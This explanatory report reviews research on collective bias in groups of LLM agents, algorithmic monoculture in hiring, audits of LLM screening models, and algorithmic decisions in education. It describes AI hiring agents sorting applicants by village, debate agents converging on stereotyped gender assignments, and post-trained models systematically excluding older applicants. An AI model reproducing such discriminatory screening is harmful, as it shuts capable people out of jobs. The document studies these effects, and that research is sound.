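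In the hiring game, any applicant had a 90% chance of earning the model a point, so it lost nothing by sorting applicants according to what had worked before. Telling models to be fair had a limited effect. Wu and colleagues then added a bonus that shrank each time a model hired from the same village for the same type of job, and almost every model except Gemini sorted less than random assignment would. If groups differed in their success rates, for example because of schooling, such a bonus could lead to fewer good hires.

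### Agents that have to agree with each other

AI agents that work together have to adapt to each other as well as learn about applicants, and they can form conventions in the process. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* using the naming game, a standard model of how groups come to share a word. Two agents from a population of 24 meet at random, and each picks a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent has a record of its last five meetings. The prompt describes a two-player game and doesn't mention the rest of the population.

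Ashery and colleagues tested three of Meta's Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With each model, every agent in a population came to use the same letter. Populations settled on some letters much more often than others, although all the letters were equally good. This happened even with models that showed no preference when they chose their first letter.

The researchers traced the cause in a simpler game with only two letters, Q and M. Agents based on Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time in their first meeting, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. They picked it 48.7% of the time in their second meeting and 56.3% in their third. The model treated the letters differently once it had a mixed history. An agent that failed to match twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, picked M next 85% of the time. An agent with the opposite history, first playing Q against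 M and then M against Q, picked Q only 45% of the time. That figure would also have been 85% if the model treated both letters alike.

That small difference then grows. If 56% of agents pick M, two agents who meet at random will match on M about 32% of the time and on Q about 19%. Agents nearly always repeat a letter that has just worked, so each round M gains users and users of Q find fewer partners.

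Ashery and colleagues also tested how hard it was to overturn a convention. They added agents that always played the other letter to populations that had already settled on one. In experiments with people that they cite, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to change everyone's behaviour. Among the LLMs, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population had started with. In Llama 3.1 populations, the convention of playing the less favoured letter collapsed even without committed agents. An unwanted convention among AI agents could therefore be very easy or very hard to remove, and the results from human experiments are a poor basis for predicting how hard it will be.

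### Are the models just repeating what they have read?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the simulation's code makes agents keep a letter once they have matched on it, so it is trivial that they continue to use it. They also objected that LLMs have been trained on the research on such games and may simply be reproducing its results.

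To test the second objection, Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the game's rules and prompted them to identify what the setup resembled. Most models recognised a coordination game and identified repeating a choice after a match as the best move. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would end up making the same choice. The researchers argue that if a model can already predict how the game goes, its play can't show that a convention arose spontaneously.

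The original team answered in Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They pointed out that the rule about keeping a matched letter is a standard part of the naming game and treats all letters alike, so it can't explain why one letter wins more often. They also asked the models how many players there were, and every response described a game against one opponent. An agent that believed it had only one opponent and always stuck to its first successful letter would make it harder for the population to agree, because different pairs start with different letters. It also wouldn't give way to a committed minority.

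The objection is stronger against the claim that conventions emerged spontaneously than against the finding of collective bias. A model could learn from published research on coordination games that groups converge, but not that M should beat Q in Llama 3.1. The uneven treatment of the letters presumably comes from training in some way, but that is different from remembering a published result.

Recall of published research is still a problem for anyone who uses LLMs to learn about people. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) found that GPT-4o and Qwen followed reports of what other people had done even when the reports clearly revealed nothing about those people's preferences. They warn that papers about human biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies for LLMs. In Gao and Bai's experiment, GPT-4o may likewise have followed the other managers partly out of imitation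 rather than because of their results. But it makes little difference to someone turned away by a group of AI agents whether the agents learned the pattern from each other or from a paper.

### The number of agents changes the result

The same team, joined by the physicist Romualdo Pastor-Satorras, then studied group size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026). They replaced the letters with eleven pairs of words, many of them with social meaning, such as "her" and "his" or "White" and "African". Running thousands of LLM agents would have been too expensive, but an agent that chooses between two words and remembers five meetings can have only 1,365 different histories. The team therefore measured how likely each of four models was to pick each word after every history, and used these probabilities to simulate populations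 of any size.

Interaction between agents sometimes exaggerated a preference that single agents already had, sometimes created one they lacked, and sometimes reversed one. A single Llama agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Models that started with similar preferences could also end up with opposite ones. Populations of Qwen and Microsoft's Phi-4 converged on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama converged on "his".

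Results are more predictable in larger populations. When GPT-4o agents had to choose between "White" and "African", groups of three agreed on "African" 60% of the time. The figure rose to 72% for groups of ten, 98% for groups of 100, and effectively 100% for groups of 1,000. As in the bargaining models, a few chance encounters can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large group they average out and the model's slight bias decides it. The group size at which the bias took over ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For two word pairs, large Llama populations failed to agree.

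A developer who tests five agents together and sees mixed results might conclude that there is no bias, then deploy 500 agents that always make the same choice. Flint and colleagues tested only populations in which every agent used the same model and could meet every other agent, so populations with mixed models or limited contact may behave differently.

### Debates that end in a biased consensus

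Some developers have several LLMs discuss a question before giving a final answer, because this often improves accuracy. In a typical debate, each agent answers, reads the others' answers, and revises its own over several rounds. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, studied when such a debate turns a slight bias into a unanimous one.

Okawa adapted a model that physicists use for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours. Suppose there are two possible answers. Let *m* be 1 if every agent gives the first answer, −1 if every agent gives the second, and 0 if they are evenly split. Ignoring random variation, the next round's value is

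*m*(next) = tanh[(*c* · *m* + *h*) / *T*]

where *c* is the total pull of the other agents' answers, *h* is the agents' own bias towards the first answer, and *T* is the sampling temperature, a setting that makes an LLM's answers more random. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1.

At a temperature (*T*) of 1 and with a slight bias toward the first answer (*h* = 0.05), 52.5% of agents give that answer in the first round, before they have seen each other's answers. If they then influence each other weakly (*c* = 0.5), the share settles at 55%. If the influence is stronger (*c* = 2), the share reaches 98% by the seventh round. Once *c*/*T* passes about 1, each round amplifies a small majority instead of letting it fade. This change is more gradual in groups of three to ten agents, which are typical for debates.

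Okawa's experiments broadly fit this account. In one, agents assigned tasks to a man or a woman, for example deciding whether John or Jane should arrange security or order the food. At low temperatures, even a weak gender bias led to near-unanimous stereotyped assignments within a few rounds. In a more realistic test, ten agents built a stock portfolio together. At low temperatures, they quickly agreed to concentrate on American companies, which reduced their returns. Groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek converged less strongly on biased choices than groups of three identical models.

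Raising the temperature helped in these debates, but in the hiring game of Wu and colleagues, most of the models they tried it with sorted the villages about as strongly as before. One possible reason is that after a village has succeeded several times in a type of job, the model is already almost certain to choose it again, so extra randomness rarely changes the answer. In Okawa's gender test, by contrast, neither answer was correct and the models' own preferences could be weak. A remedy that works for agents who influence each other may therefore fail for an agent that learns from its own results.

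### What a test of one model can miss

Many bias tests consist of a single question with no history. Such a test would have found no bias in Llama 3.1's choice between Q and M, because the bias appeared only after two meetings. It could also miss the sorting of the four villages, which involved only one model but depended on feedback from earlier hires. Testing a model over a series of decisions would catch the sorting, and testing it with the kinds of histories that groups produce could catch the bias between Q and M.

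Flint and colleagues could do this for every possible history only because the game was so small. They still had to simulate the population to learn which word would win. A hiring agent reads CVs, job descriptions and messages from other agents, so nobody could list all the histories it might have. Developers would have to run realistic groups of agents, as large as the groups they plan to deploy, and observe what the agents do.

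The naming game differs from a hiring decision because both players earn the same whichever word becomes the convention. When GPT-4o agents settled on "African" rather than "White", no African person gained anything, and the result doesn't suggest that the same agents would favor African applicants. Okawa's test with John and Jane comes closer to a decision about people, but the tasks were imaginary and the agents had only the names to go on. These experiments show that groups of AI agents can have preferences that their members lack when tested alone, but not how often this would affect who gets a job.

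A direct test would combine the two kinds of experiment. Researchers could give several copies of a current screening agent realistic CVs from equally qualified groups and decide at random which hires succeed. Half of the agents would see only their own results, and the other half would see every agent's. Because the groups would be equal by design, a gap that appeared only among the agents that shared results would have to be caused by sharing. Repeating the test with 5, 50 and 500 agents would show whether the gap grows with the number of agents.

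## Hiring: what happens when many employers use similar screening models

Gao and Bai found that managers who share their results can end up avoiding the same groups. Employers who share nothing can reach a similar result by using the same software. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for cases where many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models. The term comes from agriculture, where one disease can ruin a region's harvest if every farmer plants the same crop. In hiring, the main worry is systemic exclusion, in which every decision-maker or model that considers a person rejects them.

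### How common automated screening is

Estimates of how many employers use automated hiring tools vary a lot, partly because surveys count different things. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 report from Harvard Business School and Accenture that found over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. An algorithm here can be as simple as a keyword filter. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) cites a UK survey in which 62% of companies used AI for hiring. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) cites a professional association's estimate that about one in four organizations uses automation or AI in hiring.

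None of these are official statistics, and none shows how many employers use the same model. The best clue is the size of individual vendors. According to Bommasani and colleagues, over 60% of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies were using software from one company, HireVue, by May 2023. But a vendor can build a different model for each client, so its clients don't necessarily share a model.

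### From one rejection to ten

Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If they all use one model with the same information and threshold, they all reject the same half.

Models don't have to be identical to have much of this effect. Suppose half of all applicants have a gap in their employment history, and ten different models each reject 80% of those applicants and 20% of the others. Each employer rejects half of its applicants, but 5.4% of applicants would be rejected by all ten, about 55 times as many as if each employer rejected half of them independently.

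Systemic exclusion creates an opportunity gap when it shuts out people who could have done the work. If the applicants lacked a skill that the job requires, ten employers would be right to turn them down. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, recount the case of Kyle Behm, which Cathy O'Neil described in a 2016 book. Several firms rejected Behm, and he eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. The US lawsuit Mobley v. Workday involves a similar complaint about one vendor's software.

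### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared model can leave employers with worse workers, even if it is more accurate than each employer's own judgement. Employers who accept some systemic exclusion in the hope of finding better workers may therefore not get them.

In one model of hiring, two employers hire one person each, in random order. Each employer ranks the candidates using either its own evaluators or an algorithm available to both, then hires the highest-ranked candidate who is still free. Every ranking contains errors, which differ between the employers if they use their own evaluators but are identical if both use the algorithm.

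Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either employer. An employer's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of an employer's hire under the Mallows model, a standard formula in which a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order.

| | Other employer uses its own ranking | Other employer uses the algorithm |
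|---|---|---|
| **Employer uses its own ranking** | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| **Employer uses the algorithm** | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each employer does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Their hires are then worth 6.18 on average, slightly less than the 6.21 they would have averaged if neither had adopted it. The algorithm raises the average value of the first hire from 7.14 to 7.36. But it lowers the average value of the second from 5.27 to 5, because the second employer now has to take the algorithm's second choice, while a separate ranking sometimes catches a good candidate whom the first employer missed.

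Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that such an algorithm exists for any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top choice in either ranking must be better on average than the second choice. The employer hiring second must also do better when the first employer's ranking is less accurate. The result doesn't apply to every algorithm, and a nearly perfect algorithm would help both employers.

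The loss in the example is tiny, and later work suggests that losses may be limited in larger markets too. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that a hiring market can lose in this way and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the markets it models. Employers can also reduce the damage by considering whom their competitors will interview instead of all pursuing the top scorers, and *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that they do much better this way.

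### Who gains and who loses when jobs are limited

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extended the analysis to markets with many employers and applicants who prefer some employers to others. Every employer wants the applicants with the highest true value but sees only an estimate of it. All employers see the same estimate under monoculture, while each makes its own under polyculture. Employers set their thresholds so that they fill their jobs, and applicants take the best offer they get.

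Employers do worse under monoculture. If many employers judge independently and very large errors are rare, a strong applicant will almost certainly impress at least one of them, and a weak applicant almost certainly won't impress any. Together, the employers therefore hire almost exactly the strongest applicants, even though each makes many mistakes. If they all share one estimate, a strong applicant whose score is too low gets no offers, and a weaker applicant whose score is too high gets the job.

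Applicants do better on average under monoculture because anyone who passes the shared threshold passes it everywhere and can choose their favorite employer. But some strong applicants are more likely both to get their first choice and to get no job at all. People who can send many applications lose some of their advantage, because applying to more employers no longer improves their chances. Monoculture could therefore narrow one kind of opportunity gap, between people who can apply widely and people who can't.

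Sharing a screening model doesn't change the total number of people without a job, because the number of jobs is fixed, which the earlier arithmetic left out. Suppose 1,000 equally good applicants all apply to ten employers, which have 500 jobs between them. If each employer independently accepted half of the applicants, about 999 people would get at least one offer. To fill only 500 jobs, each would have to reject about 93% of applicants, since 0.933¹⁰ is about 0.5. With one shared model, each would reject 50%, and 500 people would still get no job.

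Hedden and Raghavan use this point to argue that monoculture changes who is left out rather than how many. They also question the argument that a group is more likely to face bias from one shared model than from every one of 90 different models. People can go without a job even if no model ranks them near the bottom. For example, someone whom every model ranks second will get no job if each model ranks a different person first. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that monoculture could raise or lower the risk of excluding a whole group, depending on how biased the available models are. They add that bias may be easier to find and fix in a single model.

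They do accept that many independent models together contain more information than one. An employer could keep that advantage by combining the models into a single score, but they doubt whether this is practical.

Their argument is a good answer to the claim that monoculture raises unemployment, but it is less convincing about opportunity gaps, which depend on who loses out. As new jobs open, a model that doesn't change will make the same mistake about the same capable person every time, while independent mistakes would fall on different people. Bommasani and colleagues note that long unemployment can damage people's health and make later interviews less likely. A group can also suffer a good deal without being shut out entirely, for example if every employer ranks its members slightly too low.

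### A deployed system with 156 employers

Bommasani and colleagues obtained data from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current employees from random people in its database. The model then recommended applicants whose results were more like the employees'. The data cover 3.4 million applicants to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. On average, the models did not recommend 42% of applications, and employers usually reject people without a recommendation.

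Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each model had independently rejected 42% of its applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, compared with about 1 in 6,000 under the same assumption. The researchers also calculated a more careful baseline using each position's own rejection rate, and total rejection was more common than this baseline for every number of applications.

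Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could affect every application that went through pymetrics for most of a year. It also had 42 models that served positions at more than one company. Someone who applied to two positions served by the same model would get exactly the same score for both.

These figures may overstate the effect of the models. The researchers had no independent measure of who could do the jobs, so some of the agreement may have been correct. People who got a recommendation may also have found work and stopped applying, which would make those who applied ten times an unusually unsuccessful group.

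A simulation avoided the second problem by having 495 models score 939 randomly chosen applicants, whether or not they had applied for the jobs. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 models, but few people can apply for every kind of job in every city. When the simulated applicants applied only to positions that shared applicants with the ones they had really chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

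The data also show that combining many employers' results can hide a racial gap. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. But in about 11% of the positions with enough data, they recommended Black applicants at less than four-fifths of the rate for the group recommended most often, and the difference was statistically significant. About 26% of Black applicants' applications went to those positions.

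### How much human employers differ

Before the spread of LLMs, discrimination varied a lot between employers. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to jobs at 108 large companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively White names. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

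The same was true of gender. There was no significant gap on average, but J-PAL, a research center that promotes randomised trials, notes in its summary that some firms favored women and others men. An applicant treated unfairly by one company could therefore often get fairer treatment at another. Some of the companies may have used algorithms, so the experiment may not measure human judgement alone.

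Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed these applications and found that total rejection was about as common as it would be if employers decided independently. They suggest that the extra agreement in the pymetrics data may be a distinctive feature of screening by a single vendor. But Kline and colleagues designed their applications to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ, and human recruiters who had never met would still tend to reject the same weak applicants. The experiment therefore can't show how often human recruiters would have agreed about the people whom pymetrics screened.

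### Ten language models and the same applicants

Bone and colleagues tested whether using different LLMs protects employers from monoculture. They studied ten open models from ten developers, including Google, IBM, Alibaba and Mistral. For each model, they compared a base version, trained only to predict text, with a post-trained version, trained further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer.

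The researchers used data from real job advertisements and online career profiles to create realistic vacancies and applicants in 76 occupations, most of which usually require a bachelor's degree. In each test, they showed a model one vacancy and two applicants and asked which applicant to interview. They changed one applicant's name and graduation date to produce eight variants, one for each combination of race (Black or White), gender (male or female) and age (under 35 or over 45). They created ten tests per occupation and ran each variant 20 times, with each applicant listed first in half of the runs, for a total of 121,600 prompts for each version of each model.

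Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. If the models had decided by independent coin flips, this would have happened to about 1% of applicants.

| | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic exclusion, all applicants | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Demographic variant with the lowest rate | 2.9% | 12.2% |
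| Demographic variant with the highest rate | 8.3% | 21.7% |

Most of the increase came from growing agreement about qualifications. How well an applicant's skills, job title and degree matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in base models' choices and 16.5% in post-trained models' choices. Demographic traits explained almost the same share in both, 1.5% and 1.6%. The models' biases also became more alike, but much less so than their other judgements.

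Outcomes differed mainly by age. Post-trained models systemically excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. On average, post-training made models 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose an older applicant, and eight of the ten models shifted in that direction. IBM's Granite 4 went from no age gap to a gap of 10 points. Effects by race and gender were less consistent. The average shift towards Black applicants nearly disappeared when the researchers left out two models.

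For one model family, Olmo 3, the researchers could also test versions saved partway through post-training. The age bias grew during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. That stage also improved the model's judgement of qualifications more than any other stage did, so removing it would lose much of that improvement.

Bone and colleagues conclude that post-training makes demographic inequality worse. The gap in exclusion rates between the most and least excluded variants did grow, from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio between those rates fell from almost three to less than two.

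The test also differs from a real job search. All ten models compared the same two people for the same vacancy, so one had to lose each time, and a weaker applicant would lose often. A real applicant faces different rivals at each employer and may do better against some of them. The profiles were also very short. An older applicant with the same job title as a younger one may have looked stalled in their career, an impression that a fuller CV could have corrected.

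J-PAL reports that the earlier experiment with human employers found a penalty of 0.6 percentage points for applicants over 40. In the post-trained models, the penalty ranged from 1.2 to 12.7 points. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the employers contacted only about a quarter of applicants, while the models had to choose one of two applicants. But an age penalty that appears in all ten models is harder to escape than one that varies between employers.

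### Why audits of single models disagree

Many researchers have tested whether individual LLMs favor certain groups, and their results seem to conflict. One of the largest tests, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), gave 29 models applicant profiles for 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. The profiles explicitly stated each applicant's gender, race and disability status. The table compares the results for the post-trained models with those of earlier experiments on human employers.

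| Compared with otherwise similar applicants | Human employers | Post-trained LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 4% more positive responses | 13% more |
| Black applicants, compared with White | 32% fewer | 9% more |
| Disabled applicants, compared with non-disabled | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |

The researchers compared ten pairs of models, with one model in each pair having post-training (which they call alignment) and the other not. Post-training increased the advantages for women and Black applicants about fivefold. It also made the penalty for disabled applicants about two and a half times as large, though still much smaller than the penalty from human employers.

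Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data of Olmo 3, the only model family they tested with fully open training data. In the safety part of its post-training data, examples that argued for equal treatment of disabled people were 34% less common than similar examples about gender and 40% less common than those about race. This fits the models' behaviour but doesn't prove that the data caused it.

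*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different result from about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. The researchers removed names and other personal details before nine LLMs scored the CVs. In every model, the racial group with the lowest pass rate passed at between 64% and 81% of the rate of the group with the highest. GPT-4o passed 77% of Asian candidates, 69% of White candidates, 66% of Black candidates and 59% of Native American candidates. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and they reported that their company's model was fairer and more accurate.

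Wang and colleagues tested whether a model treats the same qualifications differently when the applicant belongs to another group, while Anzenberg and colleagues tested which groups pass when real people apply with their own qualifications. A model can therefore favor a group in the first audit and select fewer of its members in the second.

Suppose 70% of greens and 30% of yellows have a degree that a model values. The model selects 70% of greens with the degree and 30% of greens without it. It gives yellows a small bonus, so it selects 75% of yellows with the degree and 35% of those without it. In a test with identical CVs, the selection rate for yellows is 5 percentage points higher. Among real applicants, the model selects 58% of greens and only 47% of yellows. If yellows have fewer degrees because of worse schooling, the bonus hasn't made up for the earlier gap.

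Results also depend on how a test indicates an applicant's race. Bone and colleagues used names and found little consistent effect of race after post-training, while Wang and colleagues stated race directly and found a clear advantage for Black applicants. A model trained to be careful about race may respond more strongly when a profile mentions it. CVs rarely state race, so the results from names are probably closer to what happens in ordinary use.

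An audit's results can also depend on what the model is asked to do. Gerszberg and colleagues found that older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were about 14% more likely to hire women than men with the same CV, but that most of the models recommended lower pay for women. An auditor who tested only hiring decisions would have concluded that the models favored women.

A screening model can also treat groups differently when their average scores are similar. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash score 10,800 invented freelancer profiles against 16 projects. Changing a name to suggest another gender or ethnicity had little effect on the average score. But the model weighted skills and experience differently depending on the group, so the same gap in a CV could lower one person's score more than another's.

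### From recommendations to jobs

The LLM audits show how models respond to prompts, and most of the audits used invented applicants. The pymetrics data show what a deployed system recommended to real employers, but not whom those employers hired. Even the experiment by Kline and colleagues tracked each application only until an employer made contact, because the applicants didn't exist.

Recruiters may ignore an algorithm's recommendation, combine it with other tools or give it more weight for some applicants than for others. Bommasani and colleagues cite studies inside companies with differing results. Work by Cowgill (2020) and by Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) suggests that employers can find better or less traditional applicants by following an algorithm's recommendations, which is evidence that automated screening can widen access. But in a study of a large company by Bursell and Roumbanis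 (2024), human judgements made with algorithmic recommendations were more discriminatory than those made without them.

Results from one company can't show what happens when its competitors adopt the same model. The first employer to use it may find good applicants whom the others overlook. Once all the employers use it, they will compete for the same applicants and overlook the same others.

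## Education: grading, predicting and grouping students

Past results also misled the US Air Force Academy when it used old student records to decide which new students should live and study together. The records showed which students had benefited from which peers, but students in the groups the academy built chose their companions differently. School systems have also used statistical models to award grades and flag students at risk of dropping out, and the makeup of a student's class or school mattered a great deal there too.

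### Squadrons built to help the weakest students

First-year students at the US Air Force Academy belong to squadrons of about 30. Squadron members live in adjacent rooms, eat, play sports and study together, and have few chances to mix with other first-years. For years the academy assigned students to squadrons more or less at random. Because students hadn't chosen their companions, Carrell, Sacerdote and West (2013) could measure how squadron members affected each other's grades in *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?*.

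They divided students into thirds by predicted grade average. Students in the bottom third got better grades when more of their squadron had high verbal scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of high scorers was associated with a gain of about 0.046 grade points. Students in the middle third showed no such gain. These results suggested that the academy could help its weakest students, without harming anyone else, by moving high scorers into their squadrons.

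The academy tried this with the roughly 2,700 students who entered in 2007 and 2008. Half, chosen at random, went into ordinary squadrons. An algorithm sorted the other half to give each student in the bottom third as many high-scoring peers as possible, while keeping the squadrons equal in size and balanced by gender and race. Some of the resulting squadrons combined about 15 of the weakest students with about 15 of the strongest, and the others consisted largely of the middle third.

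| Students, by predicted grades | Predicted effect on grade average | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom third | +0.053 | −0.061 |
| Middle third | +0.016 | +0.082 |
| Top third | +0.003 | −0.012 |

The weakest students lost about as much as the researchers had expected them to gain. The gap between the bottom and middle thirds was about 0.14 grade points wider than under random assignment.

Bad luck is unlikely to explain the weakest students' losses. Carrell and colleagues simulated the experiment 1,000 times, assuming their original estimates were right, and these students lost ground in only 39 runs. The old pattern also persisted in the ordinary squadrons of the same two years, where weak students still seemed to do better when they had more high-scoring peers.

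The designed and ordinary squadrons differed in whom students spent time with. In a later survey, students named up to five friends and up to five study partners from their first year. The share of high scorers among weak students' friends was less than 1 percentage point higher in the designed squadrons than in ordinary ones. It would have been about 11 points higher if weak students in the designed squadrons had picked friends from their squadron at random. Weak students there mostly chose each other, and strong students avoided them more than strong students in ordinary squadrons did. Records of roommates, whom students could choose in their second semester, showed a similar pattern.

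Carrell and colleagues think the designed squadrons split into cliques. A weak student in an ordinary squadron has many middle-ability classmates and will probably join a mixed study group. But 15 weak students are enough to form several study groups among themselves. As in the segregation models, the people each student dealt with mattered more than who was nearby.

The survey is the weakest part of this evidence. Only about a quarter of the students gave usable answers, and stronger students were more likely to respond. The researchers also can't rule out that weak students had relied on classmates in the middle, whom the algorithm had moved elsewhere. In another attempt, assigning mixed study groups within each squadron might prevent the harm if cliques caused it, but wouldn't help if the cause was the loss of those middle students.

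More testing on the old records would probably not have prevented the mistake. Before the experiment, chance had occasionally produced squadrons with many weak and many strong students. By four of the five definitions the researchers tried, weak students in those squadrons had done slightly better than usual. The academy discovered the harm only because it had kept half its students in ordinary squadrons for comparison.

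### How England graded students without exams

In March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of COVID-19. In England these included A levels, which students usually take at 18 and universities use to choose applicants. For each subject, teachers instead gave the exam boards the grade they judged each student would probably have got and a ranking of all the students taking that subject at their school.

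Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains why the exam regulator didn't simply use teachers' grades. Those grades would have raised the share of A-level entries with the top grade, A*, from 7.7% to 13.9% in a single year. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how students would do on a good day, and some schools were more optimistic than others. Ofqual did use teachers' rankings of their students, because research suggests teachers rank students more accurately than they predict grades.

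An algorithm then used each school's past results to work out how many of each grade it should get. For each grade, it calculated

*P* = *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

where *P* is the percentage of this year's students who should get that grade or better, and *c* is the percentage of the school's students who did so in recent years. The rest of the formula adjusts for how strong this year's students are. Students take exams called GCSEs at about 16, and national data show how GCSE results relate to A-level grades. From that relationship, *p* is the percentage one would have expected among the school's past students, and *q* is the percentage one would expect among its current students. The adjustment shrinks if GCSE results are missing for many students, and *r* is the share who have them.

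Ofqual gives the example of a school with 35 students taking a subject. In the previous three years, 42.7% of its students had got a B or better. National data predicted 38.3% for those students and 43.7% for the current ones, so the new group looked stronger by 5.4 points. GCSE results were available for 89% of the group, so the algorithm added 0.89 × 5.4, or 4.8 points, to the school's 42.7%, which gave 47.5%. That is 16.6 students out of 35, or 17 after rounding, so the 17 students their teachers had ranked highest got a B or better.

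| Grade | A* | A | B | C | D | E | U (fail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' ranking | 1–3 | 4–8 | 9–17 | 18–28 | 29–32 | 33–34 | 35 |

A last step could move students near a boundary up or down a grade to bring national results into line.

This calculation doesn't use the teachers' grades. The student ranked 35th fails, even if the teacher expected all 35 to pass, because a few of the school's earlier students had failed. The student ranked 18th could have got a B only by displacing a classmate. Good GCSE results wouldn't have helped much either, since the algorithm used them only to describe the group. If nobody at a school had got an A* in three years and its new students looked no stronger than the old ones, the formula would give that school no A* grades before any national adjustment, however good its best student was.

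### Why small classes did better

Past results from a handful of students are a poor guide to the next handful, so Ofqual made an exception for small classes. It averaged the school's current and past numbers of entries in the subject. If the average was below 5, students got their teachers' grades, and if it was above 15, they got the algorithm's. In between, the school's results combined the two, weighted equally at an average of 10.

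The exception for small classes made statistical sense, but teachers' grades were usually higher, so students in those classes tended to do better for reasons unrelated to their work. Ofqual expected this and considered marking larger classes down to keep the national average steady. Students in larger classes would then have got lower grades than their schools' records justified, so Ofqual let overall grades rise. When it simulated the effect of generous teacher grading, the exception raised the share of A* grades by 12.8 percentage points in Classical Greek and 7.8 in Latin, but by only about 0.6 across all A levels.

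FFT Education Datalab (2020), a research group that analyses English school data, estimated that about one in ten A-level entries from independent (private) schools was in a subject taken by five or fewer students at the school, a larger share than at any other type of school. When the results came out in August, The Guardian (2020) reported that the share of A and A* grades had risen by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools, to 48.7%. It had risen by 2 points at comprehensives, which are state schools that don't select by ability, and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Channel 4 News pointed out that these colleges had the largest classes.

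Class size may not explain all of this. FFT Education Datalab calls the class-size explanation a working hypothesis and says that stronger students or a different mix of subjects could also have raised results at independent schools. State schools under local authority control had about two-fifths of their entries in classes of 15 or fewer, a similar share to independent schools. Some people argued that any general rise in grades would add more points at schools that already had more top grades. That could account for much of the difference between independent schools and comprehensives, but it hardly explains why top grades barely rose at the colleges.

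The algorithm lowered almost 40% of teachers' assessments in England by at least one grade, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*. Ofqual emphasised that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's assessment, but a single grade can decide whether someone gets a university place. Ofqual also compared results across demographic and socio-economic groups and found no evidence that the process introduced bias. Such a comparison can miss a lot of unfairness, because if a strong student at a weak school loses a grade and a weak student at a strong school gains one, the average for any group that contains them both stays the same.

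### After the algorithm

Ofqual abandoned the method on 17 August 2020. Students got their teachers' grades unless the algorithm's were higher, and Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, apologised publicly. Ofqual accepts in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021* (2021) that the method did not command public confidence.

Dropping the algorithm didn't close the gap between private and state schools. According to the Department for Education's *16 to 19 performance* statistics, the share of A* grades in the final results rose from the previous year by about 11 percentage points at independent schools, 6 at state-funded schools and 4 at colleges. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found some sign that teachers had been slightly more generous to small classes, so these classes may have kept part of their advantage.

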